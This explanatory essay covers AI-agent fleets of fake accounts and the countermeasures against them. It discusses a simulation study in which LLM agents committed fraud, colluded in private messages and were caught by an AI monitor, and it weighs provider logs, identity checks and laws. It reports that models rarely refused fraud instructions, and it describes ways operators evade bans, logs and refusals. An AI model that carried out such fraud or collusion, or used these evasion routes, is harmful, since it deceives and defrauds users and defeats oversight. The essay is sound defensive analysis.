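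The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. Both figures make it look better than it was, because 90% of the agents were ordinary at the start. A detector that flagged nobody would have been right 90% of the time at first, and more often once bans had removed some malicious agents.

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated financial fraud with 100 ordinary agents and 10 malicious ones. The malicious agents could also send private messages, in which they tried to persuade ordinary agents to transfer money. The table shows the results when the malicious agents used the model DeepSeek-V3.

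| Countermeasure | Ordinary agents defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warnings on posts and in private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| Bans based on an AI monitor | 3% | 6.7% |
| All ordinary agents share warnings | 2% | 12.5% |

The paper treats the rise from 45.8% to 50.0% as a dangerous sign that the agents had adapted to the warnings. This is doubtful because only 10 to 15 agents lost money in these runs, so one or two conversations could explain the difference. The paper also pairs the 45.8% with three different baselines for the share of victims (11%, 12% and 15%). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the malicious model, warnings reduced the success rate of private conversations from 52.9% to 46.2%.

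The evidence for bans is stronger. Using only public posts and comments, the monitor with DeepSeek-V3 detected about three quarters of the malicious agents and flagged no ordinary ones. The task was fairly easy, though, because the malicious agents started with 140 fraudulent posts. A fleet that praises a product need not post anything so incriminating. Sharing warnings worked nearly as well when only half of the ordinary agents took part, but these agents were following instructions to warn others, and real victims may be too embarrassed to do so.

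*When AI Agents Collude Online* also tested what happened when the malicious agents couldn't coordinate in private. With DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of victims was 41% when they could coordinate and 17% when they couldn't. A platform could interrupt this coordination if the agents used the platform's own messages, but not if they shared a file on the operator's computer.

As described, neither simulation let the operator replace banned agents. On a real platform, the operator could verify ten new accounts with American phone numbers for $2.60. Bans therefore probably look more effective in the simulations than they would be against a real fleet of disposable accounts. The simulated results may be more accurate for fleets whose personas need a long history before anyone trusts them.

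### What a model provider can see

If the operator of 200 accounts uses an AI company's model over the internet, the company can log each request and reply, along with the customer's payment details and network address. These logs may include the instructions behind the posts, which the platform can't see. The biographies of all 200 personas could appear under one customer account, which would be much stronger evidence of a single operator than any similarity between the accounts' posts.

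These logs can also reveal an operator's intentions, as they did for OpenAI in the Russian case of October 2026, but the provider still has to interpret them because legitimate customers can make similar requests. A novelist might ask for 200 characters with different opinions, and an advertising agency might write posts for clients who publish them openly. The provider may not know where the text ends up or whether the accounts posting it are fake. An operator can also divide the work among several customer accounts or companies, so that each provider sees only a few personas.

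Cooperation between platforms and model providers would help. A platform that found a suspicious post could ask a provider whether its model had written it, and the provider could then check what else the same customer had requested. But this would mean searching customers' private requests, including those of genuine users, such as a nurse who only wanted help with her English. Limiting searches to accounts that the platform already has good reason to suspect would reduce the intrusion.

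If the operator runs a downloaded model on its own computers, as the operators in Iran, China and Israel could, the requests never reach the developer, so the developer has no record of them. If the operator rents computers instead, the company that owns them might have payment and connection records but would not necessarily log what the model writes.

Models' safeguards are a weak substitute for providers' logs. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, nearly all the models followed instructions to commit fraud and rarely refused an action. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the paper calls the most conservative, refused only 0.3% of the time. Newer models may refuse more often, but an operator who has downloaded a model can try to stop it from refusing.

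### Identity checks and other remedies

Schroeder and colleagues want to make fleets more expensive to run and easier to discover, because they do not expect any defence to stop every fleet. They consider stronger identity signals one of the most promising approaches. Platforms could use cryptographic credentials that let people prove they are real while posting anonymously, and could ask them to verify themselves again periodically.

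Another proposal is to charge a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, a fleet of 200 accounts would cost $2,400 a year, compared with $52 for the original American phone numbers. The platform could also compare the accounts' payment records. But some people can't afford even a small fee or have no way to pay online.

Identity checks can exclude or endanger people too. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no identity documents and that biometric checks, such as face scans, threaten privacy. Requiring real names might deter bots but would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers. Anonymous credentials reduce this danger only if nobody keeps a record linking the credential to the person's posts.

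Operators could also rent verified accounts. More than a million Facebook accounts ended up in the collusion networks, many of them because their owners wanted free likes, so some people would presumably let an AI agent use their account for money. Periodic checks would catch hijacked accounts but not rented ones whose owners are willing to verify themselves again. The fleet would then consist of real people's accounts, with ordinary phone numbers and sign-up histories, so the platform would have to look for the service acting through them, as Facebook did in 2017.

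Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination and let outsiders audit the results. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Facebook's response to the collusion study gives some reason for caution. Zubair Shafiq, who co-wrote it, told CBS News that the company worked with the researchers but at one point tried to prevent publication, and later agreed to let them submit the paper.

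A platform that refused to comply could lose access to app stores or advertising markets. But a government could use this penalty only against platforms it dislikes. Politicians may also be reluctant to restrict methods that help their own campaigns, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge.

Another proposal would require companies to tell users promptly when they flag their accounts for coordinated behaviour. This would give innocent users a chance to object, but it would also give operators the quick feedback that helped the Instagram services adapt. A platform could delay the notice while it investigates, but a wrongly flagged user would not know to object until the notice arrived.

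Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a fleet and let users hide them. If the labels draw on users' reports, however, a fleet could report its opponents and vouch for its own posts. Schroeder and colleagues are more cautious about defensive AI agents that would answer manipulation with clearly labelled messages, because a government could use these agents to drown out its critics.

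A proposed "AI Influence Observatory" would let universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions share evidence. It could connect a provider's logs with a platform's account records, but only if the companies agreed to share them. It may be simpler to make fleets less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that fleets have spread, and could give fake engagement less weight when they rank posts. This would hurt sellers of likes but have little effect on operators funded by a government.

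### Laws against fake engagement

Platforms have used general laws against engagement sellers. Facebook's *Cracking Down on the Sale of Fake Accounts, Likes and Followers* (2019) announced a lawsuit that accused sellers of misusing its trademarks, among other things. Facebook also asked the court to stop them from using web addresses that contained its brand.

In the United States, a more specific Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited selling or buying fake followers, likes and views since October 2024. It applies when they misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose and the seller or buyer knew or should have known that they were fake. The rule also bans reviews by people who don't exist, including reviews written by AI. Marta's blender review would probably break the rule, but her election posts would not, because it covers only commerce.

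A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law might not cover an operator who only wanted to spread distrust.

The European Union's Digital Services Act instead places duties on the platforms. The largest ones have to assess and reduce the risks that their services create, including manipulation through fake or automated accounts. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for neglecting these duties, even if the fleet's operator is in a country whose courts would not act.
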